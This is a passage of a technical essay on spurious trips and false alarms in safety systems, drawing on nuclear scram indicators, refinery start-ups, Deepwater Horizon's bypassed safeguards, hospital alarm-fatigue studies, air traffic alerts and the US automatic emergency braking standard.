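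Suppose a plain trip has a probability of 1 in a million, an invented but plausible value, and the other 16% of trips, the complicated ones, have Waterford's 6 in a million. At 0.45 scrams a year, the total is about 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year, more than half of it from the complicated trips. Halving only the plain trips would reduce the total by about 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, less than a tenth of the first estimate. Eliminating half of the spurious trips would reduce it even less, because they are only some of the plain ones.

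The most serious events are rarer and of a different kind. Hunter counts 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. Both began with a loss of grid power, which no change to a reactor's trip points would have prevented.

The same arithmetic shows how much reliability a designer can give up to avoid false scrams. Suppose a reactor really needs a scram once in ten years, and a failure to scram always damages the core. The second assumption is too pessimistic, since plants have other ways to stop the reaction. A change that halves the scrams and so lowers the core damage frequency by 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ a year would make the plant safer only if it raised the probability of failure on demand by less than 2.7 in 100,000. With the lower estimate of 0.2 × 10⁻⁶, the limit is 2 in a million.

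### Could the count discourage a necessary scram?

In 2000 some industry representatives objected to including manual scrams in the indicator. They feared that an operator who should shut the reactor down might hesitate because the scram would count against the plant.

The NRC agreed to test an alternative, "unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 critical hours". This measure included any unplanned shutdown completed within 15 minutes after operators began to insert rods, inject boron or stop the reaction by other means. It did not single out scrams, but a quick shutdown still counted against the plant. Twenty-one reactors took part in a six-month trial that began in October 2000.

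NRC's *Results of the Pilot Test of the Proposed Changes* (2002) reports that both indicators recorded the same eight scrams. The staff then reviewed the 92 scrams of 2000 and found 13 that the new indicator would probably have missed. A simple clarification would have captured six of those, but nobody could find a simple one for the other seven. The NRC also concluded that the new indicator did nothing to resolve the original concern, and it kept the old one.

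That is a fair reason to reject the replacement, but it does not answer the objection. The trial could not show whether operators hesitate, because neither count includes scrams that an operator should have started but did not. The best defence of the indicator may be its wide Green band. A reactor that is critical for 7,700 hours a year can have three scrams and score 2.7, so at most plants one more scram would not move the plant out of Green. The incentive to avoid a scram is stronger at a plant that has already had several. GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, reported that the Callaway plant in Missouri moved to closer oversight after three unplanned scrams and unusually few operating hours in 2020. A plant with three scrams crosses the threshold if its reactor was critical for fewer than 7,000 hours.

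A limit on *spurious* trips, like the one in IEC 61511, avoids this problem in principle because justified shutdowns don't count toward it. But someone has to decide afterwards whether each trip was justified, and the people running the plant have a stake in that decision. King cites the objectivity of scram data as one reason for using it.

The NRC has a second indicator, which counts scrams with complications such as a loss of main feedwater or of power to the emergency circuits. More than one such scram in four quarters puts a plant in the White band. *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper* (Riti, 2026), written for the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, proposes abolishing this indicator. It argues that the main indicator already includes these scrams, that inspectors follow up every unplanned scram anyway, and that the definition causes constant queries. The two indicators do overlap,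 but abolishing the second would leave only a count that weights the most and least dangerous scrams equally.

### Start-up in refineries and chemical plants

The nuclear estimates concern what happens when a plant stops, but in the process industries the greater worry is restarting it. During a start-up, operators set many valves by hand in a fixed order, while levels and temperatures pass through ranges they never reach in steady running. Some protection also has to be off for part of the start-up. For example, a low-flow trip would prevent a pump from starting, because the flow begins at zero. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, warned refineries and chemical plants about restarts after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

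Figures for the size of the danger are often repeated but are less solid than that suggests. The best known, usually credited to the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, is that process safety incidents occur five times as often during start-up as during normal operation. This could mean five times as many incidents per hour or five times as many in total, and the difference is large. If a unit spends 1% of its time starting up and the figure is a rate per hour, about 5% of its incidents happen during start-up. If the figure compares totals, more than 80% do, and an hour of start-up is about 500 times as dangerous as an hour of normal operation.

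Neither version gives the chance of a serious accident in one restart after a false trip, so the heater example uses an invented figure. The process industries appear to publish nothing comparable to the NRC's estimates for individual events.

The standard example of a start-up accident is the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the CSB's investigation, operators were restarting a distillation tower and pumped liquid into it for more than three hours with the bottom outlet closed. The level instrument covered only the lowest part of the tower and was badly calibrated. It showed a level below ten feet, and falling, when the liquid had risen to more than 150 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed into the pipe at the top, forced the relief valves open, shot out of a vent stack and ignited.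 Those killed were in or near office trailers that BP had placed close by.

Texas City shows how badly a restart can go, but it is only indirect evidence for a limit on spurious trips, because the start-up followed a planned maintenance outage of about a month rather than a false trip. Maintenance crews open equipment and disturb instruments during a long outage, whereas a plant that tripped an hour ago is mostly as the operators left it. However, nobody has prepared for a restart after a false trip, and operators may be under pressure to hurry. The accident also supports the case for automatic protection, since a working function that shut off the feed when the liquid level was high would have prevented it.

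### Accidents that began with a trip

It is hard to find a major accident that clearly began with the false trip of a safety function, though in several, some piece of equipment tripped first. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in 1988, a pump tripped and would not restart, so the crew started the spare. According to the public inquiry, the spare was probably missing a relief valve, which maintenance workers had removed, and gas condensate leaked out and exploded. The disaster killed 167 people. Investigators never established why the first pump had tripped.

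At Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, in 1998, pumps that circulated warm oil tripped and stayed off for hours. A heat exchanger became so cold that its steel turned brittle, and it broke when operators restarted the flow of warm oil. Two people died. Although the restart caused the break, the trip was not spurious, because it followed a real disturbance in the process.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island began with a spurious stop in ordinary plant equipment, but the reactor scram that followed was correct. A fault in a water-purification system, most likely water in an air line that controlled its valves, stopped the main feedwater. The reactor lost its normal cooling and scrammed seconds later. Then a relief valve stuck open, closed valves blocked the standby feedwater for eight minutes, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half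 of the core melted.

The nearest match, at Davis-Besse in Ohio in June 1985, did no lasting harm to the reactor. One of the two main feedwater pumps tripped because of a control fault, and the reactor scrammed about half a minute later. A protection system then reacted to a false signal of low water in the steam generators and closed the main steam valves, which cut off the steam that drove the other main pump. An operator who tried to start the standby feedwater pressed the wrong buttons, and both standby pumps tripped. The plant had no feedwater for about 12 minutes, until the crew restored it largely by hand. The false signal would probably have caused just a shutdown and some repairs on a normal day, but here it disabled the second main pump soon after the first had failed.

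## Deepwater Horizon, hospital monitors and how people respond to false alarms

The other safety argument for a limit on spurious trips is that people ignore or disable protection that often trips falsely. According to testimony, the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon disabled safeguards for this reason. Hospitals and air traffic control centers have measured how people respond when many alarms are false.

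### The disabled safeguards on Deepwater Horizon

Deepwater Horizon was a floating Transocean rig drilling the Macondo well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the well and exploded on board, killing 11 people. That July, the rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, told federal investigators about two safeguards that the crew had disabled.

One was the general alarm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), Williams had discovered about a year earlier that it was in "inhibited" mode. A fire or gas detector could still trigger a warning on the control panel, but not the alarm throughout the rig. Williams said he was told that managers did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. He had complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion.

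The other safeguard was an automatic shutdown. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) identifies it as protection for an electrical panel in the drillers' cabin, not a gas valve as the newspaper described it. The panel controlled the blowout preventer, the assembly of valves on the seabed that can seal a well. Sparks inside the panel could ignite gas, so a supply of clean air kept the pressure inside higher than outside. If the pressure fell, for instance because someone had opened the panel's doors, the system cut the power, and the crew had to clear and restart the panel. They had bypassed this shutdown to avoid needless stops. Williams testified that when he reactivated it, a supervisor rebuked him and said that it had been bypassed for five years and that Transocean's other rigs did the same.

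These stops were false demands rather than equipment failures, because the pressure really had dropped but there was no gas nearby. A needless stop left the drillers with one less way to close the well, so convenience was not the only possible reason for the bypass.

Transocean disputed the account. It said the rig's hundreds of fire and gas alarms were tested, in good condition, "not bypassed and monitored from the bridge". A person on the bridge controlled the general alarm, and the company defended this arrangement by saying that repeated false alarms make a rig less safe. It also released part of an inspection report from that April. According to a news extract on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website, the inspectors had found no gas detectors inhibited except those being serviced.

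The two accounts are partly compatible, because an inhibited detector still reported to the bridge. *USCG Deepwater Horizon Investigation Report REVIEW*, from the maritime news site gCaptain, adds that inhibiting detectors is reasonable in places such as a welding shop, or a cabin where shower steam may set off a smoke sensor. But Transocean's description of the equipment looks too favorable. An audit for BP seven months before the accident had found two gas detectors and seven fire detectors out of order. The detection panel in the drillers' cabin was showing faults that made the system inoperable, and the drillers on duty did not know about them.

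### What the investigators concluded about cause

None of the official investigations treated the disabled safeguards as the origin of the disaster. The joint final report by the Coast Guard and the federal offshore regulator named the failure of a cement barrier in the well as a central cause, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Report cites decisions, multiple causes for Macondo well blowout, oil spill* (2011). The crew closed the blowout preventer, but CSB (2016) found that oil and gas had already passed it and continued to flow onto the rig.

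The Coast Guard listed the bypassed alarms and shutdowns among the failings that made the disaster harder to prevent or limit. Gas may have entered the unprotected panel and ignited there, but the investigators could not determine where the ignition occurred. They thought it could also have happened at other electrical equipment near the drill floor or in the engine rooms.

The silent general alarm probably mattered less than the headlines suggested. According to *Worker* (2010), WBUR radio's report of the hearing, Williams testified that a fully working system would likely have sounded before the explosion. But the bridge received several gas alarms before the first explosion, and the crew did not sound the general alarm by hand, although their procedures required it once two detectors had activated. Those who died were last seen on or near the drill floor or in the mud pump room, so few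 of them can have needed waking, though an earlier alarm might have given some of them time to move.

Deepwater Horizon is therefore good evidence that needless alarms and stops can lead a crew to disable protection, but much weaker evidence that disabling it killed anyone. It also doesn't show how common the practice is, because the remark about the entire fleet is one man's recollection of what a colleague said, and no published count relates the false trips on Transocean's rigs to the bypasses.

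### How many hospital alarms are false

Hospitals can supply the counts that are missing from industry, because their monitors record every alarm. A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a value leaves its set range or the software detects a dangerous rhythm. Staff can become less responsive to these alarms, an effect usually called "alarm fatigue" and also known by an older name, the "cry-wolf effect".

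Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in the five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco for the 31 days of March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. The monitors generated 2,558,760 alarms, most of which appeared only as text on a screen. The other 381,560 were audible, which the researchers reported as 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

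Four nurses with doctorates then judged 12,671 heart rhythm alarms of six serious types, comparing each with all seven available heart traces and with other measurements. An alarm indicating that the heart had stopped was false, for example, if the blood pressure still showed a pulse. They classed 88.8% of the alarms as false. Many false alarms occurred because the heart's electrical signal was too weak on some traces, so the software missed beats that were visible on others.

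Even correct alarms often required no action from the staff. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes that ended too soon to need treatment, which leaves about 12 that did need it. The hospital's settings also added audible alarms. The manufacturer's default for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, was only a text message, but the hospital had changed it to a beep. Such settings are equivalent to a trip point set too close to normal operation.

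The 88.8% is the share of alarms that were false, not the false positive rate, so it depends on how many patients had dangerous rhythms. Drew and colleagues did not measure how nurses responded to the alarms.

### Do nurses respond more slowly?

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) measured how nurses' response times varied with their exposure to nonactionable alarms, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. They filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours at a children's hospital in Philadelphia, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on an ordinary ward. They called an alarm "actionable" if it was correct and led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. By this definition, 87.1% of the alarms about patients' conditions were nonactionable in intensive care and 99.0% on the ward.

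The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door, and they grouped the alarms by how many nonactionable ones the same patient had produced in the previous two hours. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had responded to half, and to 90%, of the alarms in each group.

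| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, half | Intensive care, 90% | Ward, half | Ward, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the median response took ten times as long in the highest group as in the lowest. On the ward the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The highest groups contain only 27 and 58 alarms, and their difference from the middle groups was not statistically significant.

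Alarm fatigue would explain this pattern, but so would workload. The nurse of a patient whose monitor sounds 80 times in two hours may be busy with other tasks, and the study was too small to adjust for that. A nurse who has just checked a child several times may also have good reason to think another loose sensor caused the next alarm. Four of the nurses said they had responded faster than usual because they were on camera.

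The same group later filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours on a medical unit of a children's hospital. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary by a US government patient safety service, reports that the mean response time was more than ten minutes and that fewer than 1% of alarms were actionable. With the larger sample, the researchers could account for differences between patients, nurses and alarms, and they no longer found an association between response time and the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. Nurses responded more slowly later in their shifts and faster when the alarm signaled a lethal rhythm. Long exposure to false alarms may still have slowed all the nurses, but that would be hard to detect in this study because they had all worked with such alarms for months or years.

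### Deaths, and attempts to reduce the alarms

The Joint Commission's *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), a warning from the body that accredits most American hospitals, reports 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 were fatal. In 36 of the 98, staff had inappropriately turned alarms off. Other contributing factors included alarms that staff could not hear in all areas (25 incidents) and improper alarm settings (21).

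The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor, but its count cannot show how often false alarms lead to deaths, because hospitals report most such incidents voluntarily. The Commission warns against drawing conclusions about frequency. The count also omits why staff turned the alarms off. The 36 incidents do show that people in hospitals disable alarms and that patients sometimes die afterwards.

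If false alarms cause the slow responses, removing them should make nurses faster, but trials that test this directly seem to be scarce. Much of the recent research counts alarms or asks nurses how tired of them they are. In a Kenyan newborn unit, *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms from blood oxygen monitors, 87% of which lasted 30 seconds or less. Waiting 30 seconds before sounding the alarm would have silenced most of them. It would also delay every real alarm, which matters little where nurses take ten minutes to arrive but could matter a lot when a heart has stopped.

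*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital in early 2024 and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If fatigue rose steadily with exposure, the nurses who worked more days should have reported more of it, though a sample of 70 could easily be too small to detect a moderate difference.

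*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* compares how intensive care nurses responded to alarms before and after they received a manual on handling them. The share of alarms they responded to effectively, by checking the alarm and dealing with its cause or informing a doctor, rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. Instruction alone achieved only a modest improvement, and nurses still silenced, ignored, switched off or answered late more than half of the alarms.

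### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists who study warning systems distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is relaxing when it is silent. A nurse relies on a monitor, for example, when attending to one patient on the assumption that it will sound if another gets worse.

In principle, false alarms reduce compliance, which is people's willingness to act when an alarm sounds, and missed dangers reduce reliance, which is their willingness to trust its silence. Making an alarm more sensitive therefore gives people more reason to trust its silence but less reason to act when it sounds, because it misses fewer dangers and gives more false alarms. In practice, either kind of error may reduce both compliance and reliance, because someone who has decided that a device is useless may disregard its silence as well as its noise.

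*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested this with student pilots, who performed a task similar to controlling an aircraft while a display warned them of possible conflicts with other traffic. As the warnings became more prone to false alerts, the students complied with them less but did better at the flying task. Ignoring an unreliable alarm frees time and attention for other work, so lower compliance is not entirely harmful.

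Bypassing an alarm harms safety in a different way, because people may go on relying on it. False alarms led someone on Deepwater Horizon to inhibit the general alarm, which made the crew more likely to miss a danger. A crew member who didn't know it was inhibited could have taken its silence to mean that no detector had found gas.

### Air traffic controllers who did not stop responding

Evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. Controllers see a conflict alert when radar data suggest that two aircraft will pass too close to each other. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five American facilities. The tracks showed whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long that took, and whether the aircraft came too close.

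The researchers classed 47% of the alerts as false. They found no more missed or late responses to true alerts, and no more aircraft passing too close, at facilities with a higher share of false ones. Increases in both would be expected if false alerts made controllers less responsive. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared, which suggests they had already seen the conflict on their own screens.

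Five facilities are a small sample for a comparison, and 47% is well below the false alarm shares in the hospital studies. Still, a plausible explanation is that controllers can check an alert against the radar display in a moment, whereas a nurse who is out of the room has to walk there. In the children's hospital, the nurse's wireless phone displayed only the room number and the word "monitor".

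Other estimates for air traffic control are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were nuisance alerts in the centers that handle cruising aircraft. Their estimate depends partly on whether controllers responded, so it cannot be used to test whether nuisance alerts reduce responses. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months to be false. The two genuine alerts were too few to measure how well controllers responded to them.

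### Is there a rate at which people stop responding?

None of this research supports a particular threshold. Bonafide and colleagues chose cutoffs of 30 and 80 alarms in two hours to separate patients with typical alarm rates from those with very high ones, not because behaviour changed at those points. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* cites earlier work in which fatigue increased as the share of alarms that were false rose from 30% to 70%, which is a trend rather than a threshold. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue.

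A gradual decline is more likely than a sudden one. Bonafide and colleagues cite a 1995 laboratory experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton on probability matching. Probability matching means responding to about the same proportion of alarms as are true, so if a quarter of the alarms are true, a person answers about a quarter of them. If people behave this way, every reduction in the share of false alarms improves their response a little, and no particular share stands out as a natural limit.

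It also matters which measure of false alarms people react to. A hospital bed with 187 audible alarms a day has about 68,000 a year, more than a million times the process heater's limit of one false trip in 20 years. If the sheer number of alarms is what wears people down, the hospital studies are irrelevant to a shutdown function that hardly any staff have ever seen trip.

If people react to the share of trips that are false, the two settings are closer. Let F be the yearly rate of false trips and D the yearly rate of real demands. When the function almost always works, the false share of its trips is F/(F + D). To keep that share at or below s, the company needs F to be at most D × s/(1 − s).

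The heater has a real demand once in ten years and a false trip once in 20, so a third of its trips are false. If a function trips falsely once in ten years but meets a real demand only once in 50, 83% of its trips are false, not far below the share for the heart rhythm alarms in San Francisco. The company would have to limit false trips to one in 50 years to bring that share down to half. A limit that protects trust would therefore have to be strictest for the functions with the fewest real demands, whereas a limit based on lost production depends on what each stop costs.

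### An alarm can be ignored, but a trip has to be bypassed

Alarms and software approval prompts both depend on a person to act, and a user can click through a prompt without reading it. A trip acts automatically, so the measurements of nurses' response times don't apply to it directly. However, people who distrust a trip can disable it beforehand or change its settings.

On Deepwater Horizon, gas detectors in the engine rooms' air intakes raised alarms on the bridge but did not stop the engines automatically. The officer on watch faced several gas alarms, but she had no training or procedure for stopping the engines in response. The U.S. Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosion in that area. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms* argues that the gas arrived too fast for the few people on watch to activate every safety system by hand. An automatic trip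 would have been quicker, but the engines also powered the thrusters that held the rig in place, so a false trip could have let the rig drift and damaged the pipe connecting it to the well.

The harm from a distrusted trip also lasts longer. A nurse who ignores one alarm can still answer the next, but a bypassed shutdown function misses every demand until someone restores it. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) for the heater's 1oo2 valves, where either valve can stop the flow, was 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. If operators bypass the function for a fraction f of the time, its PFD rises to about f + 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, counting only the valves. Seven hours of bypass a year is then enough to exceed the limit of 1 in 1,000 for safety integrity level 3.

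This provides a way to test the argument from trust. The 2oo2 valves, which must both close to stop the flow, had far fewer false trips but a PFD of 8.8 × 10⁻³. They are the safer choice only if they prevent more than about 75 hours of bypass a year. Because they prevent about one false trip every 20 years, each prevented trip would have to avert roughly 60 days of bypass on average. A bypass that lasts only while technicians look for a fault is far shorter than that, but a permanent one is much longer. If one false trip in 30 led to a five-year bypass, like the one Williams described, the two designs would be about equally safe.

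Nobody appears to have measured how often a false trip leads to a lasting bypass, so we cannot yet use this argument to set a number in the specification. The calculation suggests a less drastic remedy than accepting less sensitive valves. If the plant limited every bypass to one week, the 1oo2 valves would remain the safer design even if every false trip led to a bypass.

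## Automatic emergency braking and the legal test for false activation

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes when a collision looks imminent and the driver has not braked enough. It is meant largely to prevent rear-end crashes, but a false activation can cause one. A false trip in a chemical plant usually brings the process to a safe state, even if restarting it is risky, whereas a car that brakes hard by mistake has no comparable safe state because the traffic behind it is still moving.

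### How a car decides to brake

An automatic emergency braking system detects objects ahead with a camera, a radar or both. Software tracks each object over successive measurements to estimate its distance, its speed and whether it is in the car's path. The time to collision is the distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second), 44 metres from a stationary vehicle, has a time to collision of about two seconds. In a typical design, the system sounds a warning when this time falls below one threshold and brakes when it falls below a shorter one.

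The time to collision at which the system must start braking rises with speed. A car that slows at a rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle it has to start braking at least *v*/2*a* before the collision would occur. At 0.9 g, which is hard braking on a dry road (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity), that is 0.6 seconds at 40 km/h and 1.3 seconds at 80 km/h. Swerving two metres to the side at 0.5 g takes about 0.9 seconds at either speed. At 40 km/h the system can therefore wait until the driver can no longer steer clear. At 80 km/h it has to brake while the driver may still be about to change lanes, so more of its interventions will probably be unnecessary.

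The danger to following traffic depends on how long the false braking lasts. If two cars brake equally hard to a stop, the second avoids hitting the first only if the time gap between them was longer than the second driver's reaction time. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and follows one second behind will hit the car in front. If the first car loses only 20 km/h in one second and then drives on, a one-second gap at 80 km/h shrinks from 22 metres to about 16 before the second driver reacts, which is alarming but usually harmless.

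In heavy trucks, hard braking can also make the trailer swing round. *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, in the truckers' magazine Land Line, recounts how a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway made a truck jackknife and nearly hit the median. In 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of false braking. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane and that the investigation was still open in late 2026.

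### What the US standard requires

In May 2024 NHTSA adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which requires AEB on all new cars and light trucks. In the final rule, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), the agency estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives a year and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries. The text in force, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, sets out these track tests:

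| Test | Speed of the car | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle ahead | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | No contact |
| Vehicle ahead moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes | No contact |
| Vehicle 12–40 metres ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h | No contact |
| Pedestrian crossing, standing or walking along the road, some tests in darkness | From 10 km/h up to 50–65 km/h | No contact |
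| Steel plate lying in the road | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |
| Gap between two stationary vehicles | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |

The last two are the false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews use to cover trenches. A flat plate can give a radar an echo like that of an obstacle. The test plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick, with its long side in the direction of travel. In the other test, the car drives between two vehicles 4.5 metres apart, as if parked on either side of its lane. The testers run both tests with and without the driver braking, and the limit applies to the deceleration that the system adds.

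NHTSA acknowledges that the two tests are "by no means comprehensive". It kept them because both scenes had caused trouble for earlier sensors and the tests should stop those faults from returning. Consumer Reports wanted the limit on added braking set at zero. NHTSA replied that very light braking is hard to distinguish from wind, tyre friction and engine drag, and is unlikely to cause a crash. The permitted braking is still noticeable, because a car that brakes at just under 0.25 g for one second loses almost 9 km/h, and it could do this every time it encounters either scene.

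The standard also prohibits manufacturers from fitting a switch that turns AEB off, except in police vehicles. The system may deactivate in certain situations, such as when the driver selects a towing mode, but it generally has to come back on each time the driver starts the car. NHTSA accepts that false activations annoy drivers but regards them as an engineering problem that a switch would not solve. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, warned that drivers might instead turn off electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, if doing so also disabled AEB, and so lose both protections.

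### The dispute over false positives

Carmakers objected more to the no-contact requirement than to the false-activation tests. Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024) lists Honda, Nissan, Stellantis, Volkswagen and the supplier Bosch among the companies that expected the rule to increase false braking. They reasoned that a car that must avoid all contact at high speed has to decide to brake earlier, with less information. Honda gave the example of a vehicle parked on the right where the road curves left. The parked vehicle appears straight ahead until the bend begins, so a system that has to decide early may brake for it.

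NHTSA called this concern hypothetical and said that a well-designed system would detect the curve. It also doubted that a last-second swerve was safer, because the driver needs a free lane and the skill to reach it at speed. It cited tests of six 2023 models as evidence that the requirement was achievable. One model avoided contact at least once in every scenario with a vehicle ahead, but in only two of five runs in the hardest scenario. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a reply to petitions that has the same title as the rule, added results from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target at 70 km/h in every run rose from 10% of 2023 models to 56% of 2024 models.

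These results show that cars are getting better at stopping for real obstacles. They don't settle the dispute, because a system can improve its score by braking earlier for everything. Answering the carmakers would require counting needless interventions by the same cars on ordinary roads.

NHTSA considered two alternatives that might have given it more information. One would have required manufacturers to document how they had designed against false braking. The other would have required cars to store data whenever AEB reduced their speed by more than 20 km/h. Volkswagen objected that judging whether an activation was justified would usually require camera footage, which most current cars could not store. NHTSA adopted neither, saying it could obtain such information in an investigation and treat excessive false braking as a safety defect. But the standard does not define an excessive rate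 and, unlike IEC 61511, does not require anyone to state a maximum.

In the November 2024 reply, NHTSA rejected requests to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, to let a car pass the test with, for example, five successful runs out of seven, and to permit an off switch. The Alliance sued in January 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule. In September, the Spokesman-Review's *NHTSA delays new car rating updates for one year at industry request* reported that the agency planned to give carmakers two more years.

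NHTSA formally proposed on 24 November 2026 to move the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* gives September 2032 for small ones. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The carmakers' doubts about meeting the first deadline therefore look better founded than NHTSA conceded in 2024, but their prediction about false braking remains untested. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* reports that the agency might reconsider the mandate if it receives evidence that unexpected braking poses a significant risk.

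### From two scenes to a rate per mile

A car's false activation rate is the sum of the rates for each kind of scene that can trigger false braking. Each of these rates is the number of encounters per mile multiplied by the probability that the car brakes falsely in an encounter. If a driver crosses a steel plate once every 1,000 miles and the car brakes falsely at 5% of plates, the plates contribute one false activation per 20,000 miles.

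The two tests cover only two terms of this sum, and a single pass is weak evidence even for those. A car that brakes at half of all steel plates has an even chance of passing one run. After five straight passes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of false braking in that scene is still 45%. It takes 59 straight passes to lower that bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. Runs on the same track are also similar, so each one adds less information than these calculations assume. The tests are better suited to catching a gross fault, since a car that always brakes for plates will fail the first run.

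The other terms of the sum remain unknown. Truckers have complained of false braking caused by the shadows of overpasses and by guardrails on curves. In the FMVSS 127 tests, the car drives in a straight line, with no overhead structures, no rain and no low sun ahead. These conditions make the tests repeatable but leave out some likely causes of false braking.

The alternative is to drive a long way and count. If false activations occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*). To support the claim that the true rate is below λ with 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%, which requires *n* to be at least ln(20)/λ, or almost exactly 3/λ. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A claim of fewer than one false activation per 100,000 miles needs 300,000 miles without any, and more if some occur:

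| False activations seen | Miles needed to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

One false activation per 100,000 miles is about one every eight years for a typical driver. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year in light vehicles, so if the standard added false activations at that rate, it would cause 30 million more each year. If one in 1,000 of those injured somebody, which is an invented figure, the 30,000 injuries would exceed the 24,321 that NHTSA expects the standard to prevent or lessen. To keep the harm to a tenth of that benefit, cars could have at most one added false activation per 1.2 million miles, and demonstrating that rate would take 3.7 million miles of driving without one.

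A single car at 50 mph would need more than eight years of continuous driving to cover that distance, but 500 test cars would need to drive only 7,400 miles each. Carmakers can also run new software in customers' cars without letting it control the brakes, and record when it would have braked. Judging which of those decisions were false is difficult. Any software change that affects braking also makes the earlier miles weaker evidence.

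### Unexpected braking in Tesla cars

The largest collection of reports on needless braking concerns a function related to automatic emergency braking. Drivers of 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars complained that the cars slowed suddenly while using adaptive cruise control or a more advanced driving feature on open roads, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act. Its closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), says the alleged defect is distinct from automatic emergency braking because it occurred only when the driver had engaged one of these features.

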